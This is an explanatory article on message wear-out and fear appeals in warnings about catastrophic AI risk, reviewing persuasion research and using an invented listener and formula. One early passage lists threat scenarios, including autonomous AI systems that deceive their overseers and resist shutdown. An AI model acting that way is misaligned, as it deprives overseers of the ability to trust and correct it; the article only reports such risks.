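# Message wear-out and fear appeals in warnings about catastrophic AI risk

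## What are message wear-out and fear appeals, and why do they matter for AI warnings?

Message wear-out is the decline in a message's effect as the same people see or hear it repeatedly. A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change what people believe or do. Advertising researchers have mostly studied wear-out, and health researchers have mostly studied fear appeals. Both matter for warnings about advanced AI because the people giving these warnings have one alarming message and expect to repeat it for years.

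People who warn of an AI catastrophe have no past case to point to, because the event has not happened. A listener who accepts the warning cannot prevent the event alone, and many listeners have heard the warning before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 on which senior people in the field had said much the same thing. The reach of such warnings has varied enormously. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days, and Jacob Coxon's on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million within days. Earlier repetition had evidently not worn the message out, and a campaigner could hardly have predicted from the wording which post would spread most widely.

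### The risk and the dispute over it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers describe several ways this could happen. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists, among others, people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, autonomous systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than humans can understand or contain.

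Some of the best-known people in the field give these warnings. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement in 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

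Others think this is wrong. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd. He complains that nobody has carefully explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting humans gone to killing all of them, and he thinks a decade of doom talk has mainly made the AI companies richer. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the industry for imposing the story.

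AI researchers disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a campaigner who quotes a single figure is choosing among their estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of 1,321 researchers to a 2023 survey question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

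### The terms

Psychologists use "fear appeal" a little more narrowly than the definition above. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a message that stresses the harm that will befall people if they do not follow its recommendations. Such a message has two parts. The threat is how severe the danger seems and how likely it seems to reach the listener. Efficacy is the listener's belief that the recommended response would work and that they can carry it out. A leaflet that reads "the people building AI think it could kill your children; ring your MP before Thursday's vote" has both parts, but many AI warnings have only the threat.

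Wear-in is the stretch of repetitions over which a message gains effect. Blair's *An Empirical Investigation of Advertising Wearin and Wearout* describes proponents of wear-in as holding that advertising grows more powerful with repeated exposure, so nobody can measure its power from a single showing. For example, a man might laugh at the idea of an AI takeover the first time he hears it, but ask how it would happen the fourth time. Wear-out is the later stretch, over which the message loses effect. By the twentieth time, the same man skips a video that would have held his attention at the fourth. Part of the reason may be tedium, the boredom and annoyance that build up as a message is repeated.

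Message fatigue is a person's weariness with a whole subject, whereas wear-out happens to a single message. *Revisiting the Psychometric Properties of the Message Fatigue Scale* describes fatigue as an unpleasant state that follows long and excessive exposure to campaign messages or similar information. Researchers measure it by questionnaire. According to *No More Messages*, a systematic review, most quantitative studies use four components: a sense of overexposure, redundancy, exhaustion and boredom. Someone who has heard the AI warning from a podcast, two newspaper columns and a relative may be weary of a new documentary on the subject before watching it. A campaign can replace a worn-out advert with a new one, but a new advert on the same subject may have little effect on a tired audience.

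Defensive avoidance means reducing fear by not attending to, thinking about or believing a message, without reducing the danger itself. An example is a father who finds the extinction argument plausible but stops reading about AI because he cannot sleep. He and the bored woman both close the page, so their behavior looks the same in a count of page views, although she might return for new material, while he might return if there were something he could do. A third person may close the page in irritation and argue with a message that seems to push or manipulate, a response psychologists call reactance.

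### Attention, belief, concern and salience

People who argue about whether AI warnings "work" often have different outcomes in mind. Attention is whether a person notices the message and stays with it. Belief is what the person takes to be true afterwards. Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about the issue, and salience is how high the issue ranks among the things they think about or vote on without being prompted.

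Denise, an invented listener, runs the office of a primary school. In 2023 she hears a scientist on the radio say that AI could end humanity. She turns the volume up and tells her husband about it that evening, but she does not believe it. Over the next three years she hears some version of the claim from a dozen other people. By 2026 she changes station within seconds when the subject comes up, so anyone counting listeners would record a failure. Yet because so many different people have said it, she now thinks there is perhaps a one in twenty chance that it is true. When a pollster asks how concerned she is about humans losing control of AI, she says "very." When asked to name the most important problems facing the country, she names hospital waiting lists and rent, and those are the issues she votes on.

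The campaign has lost Denise's attention, gained some of her belief and most of her concern, and done nothing for salience. Her answers on concern and salience are plausible, given the polling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which a steady share of about 60% of people say that loss of control over AI concerns them. It also reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

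A falling audience is therefore weak evidence that concern has worn out, and even a hundred million views are weak evidence that anyone will vote differently.

### How AI warnings differ from adverts and health messages

Advertisers can count purchases, so a customer who is tired of an ad but still buys the product counts as a success. AI campaigns have no comparable measure. Their goal is usually a law or a treaty, which may take years and will have many other causes, so researchers rely instead on what people say about their beliefs and intentions.

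Health messages seem a closer comparison because many of them are frightening, but nearly all of them offer a remedy that the listener can use. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled experiments on topics such as bicycle helmets, condoms, breast self-examination and vaccination. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, quote a typical message that cleaning a wound matters but a vaccine is the best protection against tetanus. A reader who gets the vaccine has good reason to stop worrying. By contrast, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, writes that a friend asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and she could find no answer in the warning that had prompted the question.

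The remedies for catastrophic AI risk are collective and political. Halting the race to build superintelligence would take "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Bigsby and Albarracín distinguish response efficacy, which is confidence that the recommended action would remove the danger, from self-efficacy, which is confidence that one can perform it. Most people have both when the action is getting a tetanus injection. Denise, however, could easily ring her MP and still be quite sure that it would change nothing. She would also need collective efficacy, the belief that enough people acting together could succeed, which a vaccination leaflet does not need to provide.

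The probability of an AI catastrophe is also disputed, unlike the danger of tetanus, and a listener who hears the warning will sooner or later hear Marcus or someone like him rebut it. Even an agreed number would frighten different people to different degrees. According to Axios, people inside a laboratory may use "a 10% risk" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety say the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people find the danger hard to engage with partly because nobody has lived through an AI takeover or knows someone who has.

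The older research is still useful for AI warnings. How bored people get with a repeated message probably depends little on whether it advertises a product or warns of extinction. Findings about fear and efficacy are riskier to apply to AI, because many of the experiments behind them offered people an action that clearly works.

### How to read d and r

Most of this research states its results as one of two effect sizes. The standardised mean difference, d, compares two groups. It is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals within a group differ:

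d = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people rate their worry about AI from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If people who read a warning average 56 and people who don't average 50, the effect size, d, is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3. Tannenbaum and colleagues found almost the same average effect for fear appeals, 0.29, across 248 samples and 27,372 people. With an effect this size, a random person who saw the more frightening message will score higher than a random person from the other group about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message had no effect. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Bigsby and Albarracín report that earlier syntheses with a positive effect put it between 0.08 and 0.52.

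The correlation, r, measures how closely two things go together across people. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. If r between message fatigue and avoidance were 0.17, about 55% of the more fatigued half of the population would also be in the half that avoids messages more, compared with 50% by chance.

The r and d scales are easy to confuse. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²), which is roughly twice r when effects are small. An r of 0.17 in one paper corresponds to a d of about 0.35, so it is a stronger effect than a d of 0.29 in another.

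### One exposure or many

Neither number alone is evidence that a message caused anything; that depends on how the researchers gathered the data. In a single-exposure experiment, they divide people at random, show one group a message once, show the other group something else or nothing, and then question both. The difference between the groups' answers is the effect of that one showing. Such an experiment cannot detect wear-out because it shows nobody the message twice. A person who reads an AI warning in a 2026 survey has also very likely seen it before, so what the researchers record as one exposure may be her thirtieth.

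In a repeated-exposure experiment, some people see a message once, others three times and others ten, and the researchers plot its effect against the number of showings. A rise in the effect is called wear-in, and a fall is called wear-out. These experiments cost more and lose more participants than single-exposure studies, and showing a message ten times in an hour is not much like showing it once a month for a year.

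Much of the work on message fatigue uses neither design. In the research that *No More Messages* covers, 16 of 35 studies were surveys and only 7 were experiments. A one-time survey cannot show whether the messages tired people out or whether people already tired of a subject notice and remember more messages about it. *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes* (2026), which surveyed American adults twice about Covid-19 and influenza vaccine messages, shows how much this can matter. Within the second round, people who reported more exposure also reported more fatigue, but higher exposure in the first round predicted lower fatigue in the second. Perhaps the people who keep seeing such messages are those who can tolerate them. Dropout may also have affected the result, since only 305 of the original 601 people took part in the second round, and the most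 tired could well have been among those who left.

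## How does repetition change what a message does?

As people hear a message repeatedly, they get to know it, which usually makes them understand it better and like it more, but they also get bored. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne combined these effects in his 1970 two-factor theory, which became the leading explanation of wear-in and wear-out in advertising research. Koch (2017), in *Again and again (and again)*, quotes an early assessment that the theory caught on because it offered an easy way to reconcile conflicting results.

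A man who laughs when he first hears about an AI takeover does not know quite what the speaker means or whether to take it seriously. Berlyne assumed that people find such uncertainty unpleasant. The second and third hearings remove some of it, so the man thinks better of the message. Berlyne called this positive habituation. It cannot go on for long, because there is only so much uncertainty to remove. Meanwhile, tedium is slight at first but grows with each repeat. Once a hearing bores him more than it helps him, his opinion of the message starts to fall. A graph of his opinion against the number of hearings therefore looks like an upside-down U.

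Other psychologists attribute the early rise to ease of processing. As Koch summarises their work, each encounter with a thing leaves a memory trace that makes it easier to take in next time, and people mistake the pleasant feeling of ease for a merit of the thing itself. This mere-exposure effect does not depend on understanding, since experimenters have produced it with drawings and meaningless syllables. The word "superintelligence" may therefore sound less outlandish the tenth time someone hears it, even if they have learned nothing about it since the first.

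### An invented example

The following formula is an illustration of the two-factor theory and not an estimate from data. In it, n is the number of exposures and e is the constant 2.718:

effect = 10(1 − e^(−n/2)) − 0.1n²

As a message is repeated, the gain from familiarity and understanding rises quickly and then levels off just below 10, while tedium grows with the square of the number of exposures.

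| Exposures | Gain | Tedium | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 0.10 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 6.32 | 0.40 | 5.92 |
| 3 | 7.77 | 0.90 | 6.87 |
| 4 | 8.65 | 1.60 | 7.05 |
| 5 | 9.18 | 2.50 | 6.68 |
| 6 | 9.50 | 3.60 | 5.90 |
| 8 | 9.82 | 6.40 | 3.42 |
| 10 | 9.93 | 10.00 | −0.07 |

The fourth exposure adds 0.88 to the gain and 0.70 to the tedium, so it still makes the message more persuasive. The fifth adds 0.53 to the gain and 0.90 to the tedium, so wear-out has begun. But a person who has seen the message six times is still about as persuaded as one who has seen it twice, and only at the tenth exposure is a person less persuaded than if they had never seen it. People who call a message "worn out" may mean that it has passed its peak or that it now does harm, and on this curve the second point comes six exposures after the first.

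### What listeners think when they hear it again

Berlyne said little about what goes on in the listener's mind. Koch objects that his theory deals with abstract shapes and sounds, leaves out the moment when a person realises somebody is trying to persuade him, and doesn't explain where tedium comes from. In 1975 the psychologist Stang proposed that people enjoy learning and so come to like what they have had time to learn. His evidence came from Turkish words and three-letter strings. If the same were true of arguments, listeners who remembered more of a message should be more persuaded by it.

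In the first experiment in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (Cacioppo and Petty, 1979), people heard a message one, three or five times in a row, or not at all. They then rated their agreement and wrote down every argument they could recall. Agreement rose and then fell with more hearings, and it was unrelated to how much people remembered.

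The second experiment also recorded people's thoughts. According to *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a summary of the work, 193 students sat in language-laboratory cubicles and heard an argument for spending more on their university. Some heard that this would not raise their tuition, and others heard that it would cost them $70 a quarter. After one, three or five hearings, they rated their agreement on a 15-point scale, then took up to three minutes to list what they had been thinking as they listened. Two judges sorted the thoughts into favourable, unfavourable and neutral, and agreed on more than 95% of them.

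Agreement was again highest after three hearings, for both the welcome and the unwelcome proposal. Students thought of fewer counter-arguments after three hearings than after one, but more after five than after three. Their minds wandered more with each increase in repetition, though only thoughts about the topic were related to agreement. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that a few repeats give people time to appreciate an argument's strengths, while further repeats bore them or make them feel pushed, so they start looking for faults.

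The evidence for that last step is weaker than the evidence for the curve. The students rated their agreement before they listed their thoughts, so some may have produced objections to justify a rating they had already given. They also listened on headphones in a cubicle and could not easily leave, so some of their irritation at the fifth playing may have been with the experimenters.

If repetition gives people time to think, it should help good arguments more than bad ones. Cacioppo and Petty tested this in 1989 with a message proposing that all final-year students sit a comprehensive exam. Students who heard the message once barely distinguished between strong and weak versions of the argument, while those who heard it three times clearly preferred the strong version (recounted in Claypool, Mackie and colleagues, 2004, *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing*).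 But Garcia-Marques and Mackie (2001) found the opposite with a message about acid rain. People who heard it once were persuaded more by strong arguments than weak ones, but people who heard it repeatedly were persuaded equally by both.

Claypool and colleagues suspected that the students cared about exams and not about acid rain. They played the exam message once or three times to 85 students. Some believed that a faculty committee had written it about a change their own university was considering, and others that high-school pupils had written it for a psychology experiment. Repetition made students attend more to the quality of the arguments when the exam looked like a real prospect, and less when it did not. The decrease was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). The two stories also gave the message different authors, so the author's standing may explain some of the difference. In a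 second experiment, which varied relevance and repetition differently, people again examined a repeated message less carefully when it mattered little to them.

A parent who thinks AI might kill her children will probably examine the argument more carefully the third time she hears it than the first. If it skips steps between a hostile superintelligence and the death of everyone, as Marcus complains, she is likely to notice. Someone who thinks AI has little to do with his own life may agree with a weak version of the argument as readily as a strong one, and his agreement is likely to be shallower.

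### Where the peak lies

Experiments on repetition have produced conflicting results. In Koch's review, attitudes improve steadily in some studies, stay the same in others, and get worse in others still. In a few, they get worse and then recover. The studies that show steady improvement mostly used material that was not meant to persuade. For persuasive messages, the most common result is the inverted U.

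*A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) pooled 268 curves from 81 articles. It found a positive slope and a negative quadratic term, so liking follows a + bn − cn², where n is the number of exposures, and peaks at n = b ÷ 2c. A negative quadratic term can also appear when liking levels off without falling, so by itself it is better evidence of shrinking gains than of eventual harm from repetition. The inverted U appeared for visual material but not for sounds, and for showings shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute. Montoya and colleagues concluded that no existing model explains this pattern well. Cacioppo and Petty's students, who only listened, did turn against their message, perhaps because it was a case for higher tuition, which a person can argue with, unlike a mere sound.

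Advertising experiments resemble campaigning more closely than most mere-exposure research does. *Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) pooled such experiments and found that attitude was most favourable at about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth exposure. Ten is at the top of the range from older experiments, in which adverts began to wear out between the third and tenth exposures.

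Some of that spread comes from which numbers of exposures researchers chose to test. Cacioppo and Petty compared one, three and five, so the only peak they could have found between the extremes was at three. Testing those same numbers on the invented curve above would give effects of 3.83, 6.87 and 6.68, suggesting a peak at three when the true one is at four.

Studies of repetition have also measured different outcomes. An earlier review, also called *Advertising Repetition* (Pechmann and Stewart, 1990), covered field and laboratory studies that measured outcomes ranging from recall and comprehension to purchase intentions and actual brand choice. There is no reason to expect all of these to peak after the same number of exposures. Recall may even fall for reasons that have little to do with memory. In *Advertising wearout*, Craig, Sternthal and Leavitt (1976) showed people print adverts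 at very high levels of repetition and found that recall of the brand names wore out, as it does in ordinary life. When a second experiment controlled for inattention and reactance, the wear-out disappeared, and people remembered the most heavily repeated adverts for at least as long as the others. Someone who scrolls past her twentieth AI warning may likewise remember the warning well.

### What moves the peak

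Koch's main complaint about the two-factor theory is that it counts exposures but ignores the time between them. *Effects of Message Repetition and Negativity on Credibility Judgments and Political Attitudes* (Ernst, Kühne and Wirth, 2017) describes an experiment by Fernandes (2013) in which that time mattered. She placed a political attack advert in a television programme. When all the repeats ran in one commercial break, viewers' opinion of the candidate behind the advert was higher after three showings than after one, but lower again after five. When she spread the repeats over three breaks, their opinion of that candidate rose with every showing. Even the longer gaps lasted only part of a television programme, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a campaign that lasts for years.

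Longer gaps between repetitions may help a message stay credible. Ernst and colleagues list three experiments on whether repeated statements seem truer in which at least a week passed between presentations. Credibility rose up to the second presentation and then stayed roughly level, even when people saw the statement six times. In two other experiments, the repeats came within a few minutes, and credibility eventually fell. Five experiments with different materials cannot prove that the gap made the difference, but their results are what one would expect if tedium fades between exposures.

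Spacing out repetitions also helps memory. Janiszewski, Noel and Sawyer (2003), in *A Meta-analysis of the Spacing Effect in Verbal Learning*, pooled 97 studies and found most of the results consistent with two explanations. One is that people who see something again after a pause have to retrieve it from memory, which strengthens the memory. The other is that they have forgotten part of it and have to work it out again. The researchers suggest that advertisers space their exposures and alternate between media that absorb people, such as television commercials, and media people notice in passing, such as billboards. However, their evidence is about remembering words, and people can remember a claim without believing it.

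Changing the message also delays tedium. Koch cites experiments in which people were more willing to change their minds when they thought a message contained new information than when they thought it was a repeat. A new picture might be enough for someone who is barely paying attention, but Claypool and colleagues' results suggest that people who care about the subject would want a new argument or new evidence. However, a statement is easiest to take in when its wording stays exactly the same, so a campaign that changes everything loses some of the familiarity it has built.

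Simple material usually bores people sooner than complex material, so the slogan "AI could kill us all" should wear out before a ten-minute explanation of how it might happen. Koch cautions that researchers have often been arbitrary about what counts as complex. Berlyne, for example, classed Chinese characters and pictures of faces as complex and the figures from a standard preference test as simple.

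The effect of repetition also depends on how well people know and like the source. Consumers tolerate more repetition of adverts from brands they feel attached to. In an early experiment, hearing a message five times instead of once made the change in attitude last better over four weeks, particularly when the source was highly credible. However, Kumkale and colleagues predicted that repetition would make the source's credibility matter less, because it helps people understand the content, which they consider a sounder basis for judgement than the speaker's reputation. If so, a Nobel laureate's name may influence people most the first time they hear the AI warning, when they have little else to go on.

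If spacing and rewriting halved the tedium term in the invented formula, to 0.05n², the peak would move only from the fourth exposure to the fifth and rise from 7.05 to 7.93. The effect at the tenth exposure would increase much more, from slightly below zero to 4.93. A campaign that has to run for years would therefore gain far more from the slower decline than from the higher peak.

### When people notice the repetition

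Repetition affects how much people trust a claim as well as how much they like it. Koch and Zerback (2011) showed people political campaign slogans one, three or six times within a few minutes. The slogans' credibility rose up to the third showing and had fallen by the sixth. In 2013 the same researchers repeated statements within interviews and found two simultaneous, opposing effects. Familiarity made a statement more believable, mostly without people noticing. But people also recognised the repetition as an attempt to persuade them, and the resulting reactance made the statement less believable.

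Koch later built a model around whether people notice the repetition and how they then respond. Some get used to it, as people on New Year's Eve jump at the first bang and soon ignore the rest. They stop following the arguments and rely on superficial cues, which may include the repetition itself. It can make a brand seem reliable or tiresome. Others become more alert with each repeat, particularly if the message is conspicuous and they can't avoid it. They think about it more, which can produce lasting agreement, but they are also the most likely to conclude that someone is trying too hard to persuade them.

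Ernst and colleagues tested whether attacks bring on that reaction sooner. In an online experiment, 205 people in Switzerland saw a poster for a fictitious vote on gene technology one, three or six times, mixed in with other posters. Every version carried the same factual statement, that 90 genetically engineered drugs help against 153 diseases. The neutral version had a slogan about supporting research. The attacking version showed a woman in a wheelchair with her hands over her face, and implied that the Green Party did not care about people like her. Participants then rated the credibility of the factual statement from 1 to 7, with these average results:

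| Poster | One showing | Three showings | Six showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.53 | 4.22 | 4.55 |
| Attacking | 3.93 | 4.50 | 3.85 |

With the attacking poster, credibility was 0.65 points lower after six showings than after three, which is close to a medium effect (d of about 0.45). The evidence for this fall is weak, because it was significant in the main analysis but not in a stricter comparison of the averages. The extra showings seem to have reduced trust in the poster without noticeably changing people's attitude to gene technology itself, which was 4.28 after three showings and 4.19 after six.

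The attacking poster in this experiment targeted a political party. An AI warning that accuses a company of gambling with children's lives is fairly similar to that poster. A warning that describes how a system might escape control is just as grim but attacks nobody, so the result may not apply to it.

Repetition can also make the speaker more credible. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports this effect in four preregistered experiments. This seems to conflict with Koch and Zerback's results, but both could be right if people trust a familiar speaker more until they notice that the speaker is trying to persuade them. How soon they notice probably depends on how obvious the speaker's motive is. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning has a less obvious motive than an organisation that ends its warning by asking for a donation.

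### What is left some weeks later

Most of these experiments measured opinion within minutes of the last exposure, when annoyance is strongest. Kronrod and Huber (2019), in *Ad Wearout Wearout*, found that annoyance with a heavily repeated advert fades faster than memory of it. People may prefer a brand whose advert they saw less often straight after exposure, but favour the more heavily advertised brand later, when the irritation has gone and the name still sounds familiar.

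The invented formula can produce the same reversal. Suppose that after some weeks half of the gain remains and all of the tedium has gone. People who saw the message ten times would then score 4.97 and people who saw it four times 4.32, although four exposures scored far higher on the day. If a fifth of the tedium remained, the four-exposure group would still be ahead, by 4.00 to 2.97. Heavy repetition works better in the long run only if people's annoyance fades almost completely, which may not happen if the next warning arrives too soon.

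The effect of a single advert can also return after it seems to have gone. *Why Even Well-Known Brands Can't Stop Advertising*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes a field experiment in which researchers showed some internet users an insurer's advert and others an unrelated public service announcement. On the first day, the advert raised the chance that a person visited the insurer's website from 0.2% to 0.8%. The effect faded within days and then returned, and its total over the next three months equalled the first day's effect. However, people need insurance from time to time, which may have reminded them of the advert. Few people have a regular occasion to remember a warning about AI, except when AI is in the news.

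### From laboratory exposures to campaign exposures

A campaign can't plan around Schmidt and Eisend's figure of ten exposures, because people in a laboratory attend to nearly every exposure. Ernst and colleagues asked a question after every poster so that participants had to look at it, and Claypool and colleagues left about two seconds of silence between playings of their message. Outside the laboratory, people talk over the radio and scroll past videos, and weeks may separate one exposure from another. People might therefore attend to only three of ten broadcasts, with time to recover in between, and the peak would come much later than the experiments suggest.

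Koch mentions two studies in which the usual effects of repetition failed to appear when people also saw adverts for competing or unrelated products. Kantar's *The wear in debate is wearing us out*, which draws on about 20 years of tracking real campaigns, reports that some adverts do not wear out with repeated exposure. Kantar sells this kind of tracking. Also, advertisers tend to drop adverts that are doing badly, so those that run long enough to track for years are probably better than average. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with any fixed limit on repetition.

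The laboratory figures also apply to a single advert shown repeatedly. Denise, the school administrator, heard the AI warning from a dozen people in different words. Research on message fatigue addresses whether different messages with the same conclusion would tire her the way one repeated advert would.

The average number of exposures can mislead a campaign even if it knows exactly how a message's effect changes with repetition. Suppose the invented formula is correct and a campaign reaches people an average of four times each, the best possible number. If everyone sees the message four times, the average effect is 7.05. But online feeds tend to show people more of what they have already clicked on, so half the public might see the message eight times and the other half never. The average number of exposures would still be four, but the average effect would be 1.71, less than half of what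 the campaign would have achieved by reaching everybody once.

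## When does a frightening message persuade, and when does it make people turn away?

A frightening message usually persuades people who believe they can do something about the danger. Some researchers think it still persuades people who don't believe this a little, while others think it has no effect on them or makes them defensive. This disagreement matters for AI because most listeners don't know of anything they could do about a superintelligence.

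### How the theory changed

In an experiment published in 1953, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students in Connecticut a 15-minute illustrated lecture on looking after their teeth. According to William Allen's summary in *Attitude and Opinion Change*, they divided 200 students into a control group and three groups that each heard a different version. All three versions gave the same facts and advice, but the most frightening one dwelt on pain, disease and damage to the body, while the mildest barely mentioned unpleasant consequences.

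Students who heard the most frightening version found it more interesting and better made than other students found theirs, but they also disliked it more. They learned just as many facts. A week later, they had not significantly changed how they cleaned their teeth, while the group that heard the mildest version had changed the most. This second group was also the most resistant to opposing claims, which should worry campaigners who have critics like Marcus.

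Janis and Feshbach thought the lecture had frightened these students more than its advice could reassure them, giving the students a motive to ignore the threat or play it down. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the possible reactions the two researchers had in mind: inattention, hostility to the speaker, and defensive avoidance, such as forgetting the message or losing interest in the subject.

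Several psychologists turned this into a theory of fear as a drive, like hunger. The theory held that moderate fear pushes people to act and too much makes them avoid the subject, so a graph of persuasion against fear would be another upside-down U. Researchers gave up on the idea in the 1970s because too little evidence supported it, according to Allen and Witte (2004) in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, a shortened French version of their main review.

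Howard Leventhal and his colleagues had already found the opposite of the dental result. An early review, *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals*, describes how a very frightening message was better than a moderate one at persuading Yale seniors to take free tetanus shots. The researchers also gave some students a campus map with the health centre marked, and asked them to work out when they could go. About 28% of those students got the injection, compared with 3% of the students without a map. Only a handful of people went at all, so the exact percentages mean little. The students already knew where the health centre was but lacked a plan for going.

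Boster and Mongeau, in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, call the early findings paradoxical because more fear produced more compliance in some experiments and less in others. In 1970, Leventhal proposed that a frightened person does two separate things, dealing with the threat (danger control) and dealing with the feeling (fear control). A smoker frightened by a leaflet controls the danger by giving up cigarettes and the fear by throwing the leaflet away. One message could prompt both responses, so more fear could raise or lower compliance. But Leventhal never specified what determines which response prevails, and Allen and Witte note that nobody tested his model explicitly.

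Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, first published in 1975, focuses on what people believe about the danger and the remedy. *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Bada and Nurse, 2019) describes the theory's two parts. In threat appraisal, a person weighs how severe the danger is and how vulnerable she is to it against the rewards of carrying on as before. In coping appraisal, she weighs how well the remedy would work and her ability to carry it out against what she would have to give up. With AI, the rewards of carrying on might include a chatbot that does her paperwork, and acting might mean giving up an evening for a campaign meeting. According to Allen and Witte, Rogers's theory explains well enough why fear appeals succeed but not when or how they fail.

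Kim Witte combined Rogers's beliefs with Leventhal's two responses in her extended parallel process model of 1992. She proposed that people judge the threat first. Someone who thinks it is trivial or unlikely to affect her pays no attention to the remedy. Someone who takes it seriously becomes frightened and goes on to judge efficacy, meaning whether the remedy would work and whether she could carry it out. If she believes both, she tries to control the danger. If she doubts either, she controls her fear instead. Threat therefore determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether they control the danger or their fear. Bada and Nurse add that a person with only moderate efficacy may start out trying to control the danger and then give up as the threat grows. A scarier warning could therefore lead such a person to avoid the problem instead of acting on it.

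### One AI warning in four versions

Suppose Denise, the school administrator, hears a scientist on the radio discussing a bill to license the training of the most powerful AI systems. The scientist could make the threat and the remedy each sound large or small.

| Threat | Efficacy | What Denise hears | What Witte would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | AI might get out of hand in a century or two, and nobody knows what to do about it. | She is not frightened and carries on making dinner. |
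| Low | High | AI might get out of hand in a century or two. Her MP is undecided on the bill, and forty calls would probably settle it. | She has no reason to think about the bill, so she does not ring. |
| High | High | The people building AI think it could kill her children within ten years. Her MP is undecided on the bill, and forty calls would probably settle it. | She is frightened, thinks a call is worth making, and rings. |
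| High | Low | The people building AI think it could kill her children within ten years, and no law will stop them. | She is frightened, sees no way to reduce the danger, and changes the station. |

In the last case, Denise could reduce her fear by telling herself that the catastrophe will never happen (denial), deciding that it is too horrible to think about (defensive avoidance), or concluding that the scientist is trying to manipulate her (reactance).

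A campaign that counted only phone calls couldn't tell three of the four Denises apart. Allen and Witte therefore advise campaigners to measure defensive reactions as well as results. If listeners never felt threatened, the message needs more threat. But more threat could make things worse if they felt threatened and became defensive, and in that case the message needs a better remedy.

Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, apply Witte's model to AI, except that they expect fear only when a person sees a serious threat and no way of coping with it, so the Denise who rings her MP would recognise the danger without being afraid of it. In their survey of 891 people in Germany, those who saw AI as more threatening reported more fear. But the questions were about AI in lending, recruitment and medicine, and a person who worries about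 a computer refusing her a loan may have no view on human extinction.

### What the pooled experiments found

Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of more than 100 articles in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). Stronger fear appeals had a small positive effect on attitudes (r = 0.14, d ≈ 0.28), intentions (r = 0.11, d ≈ 0.22) and behaviour (r = 0.15, d ≈ 0.30). They also made people more defensive (r = 0.20, d ≈ 0.41). The same messages set off both responses, as Leventhal had supposed, and people who reacted more defensively tended to follow the advice less (r = −0.18).

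Witte's model also implies that threat and efficacy multiply each other's effects, but she and Allen did not find this. Suppose high threat alone adds 2 points to persuasion and high efficacy alone adds 1. A message with both would gain 3 points if the effects simply added up, and more than 3 under Witte's model. Witte and Allen found no significant extra gain. High threat with low efficacy also persuaded people more than low levels of both, which the model does not predict. They suspected that too few studies had measured all four combinations to detect an extra gain. Even so, a bleak warning with no remedy might prompt more phone calls than a dull one, while also making more people change the station.

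Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were much stricter about which studies to include. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than intentions. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that nobody should use threatening messages unless a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

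Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed far more evidence, the 248 samples that produced their average effect of 0.29. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.55), compared with 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) for messages without one. No kind of message, recommended action or audience had an average effect significantly below zero.

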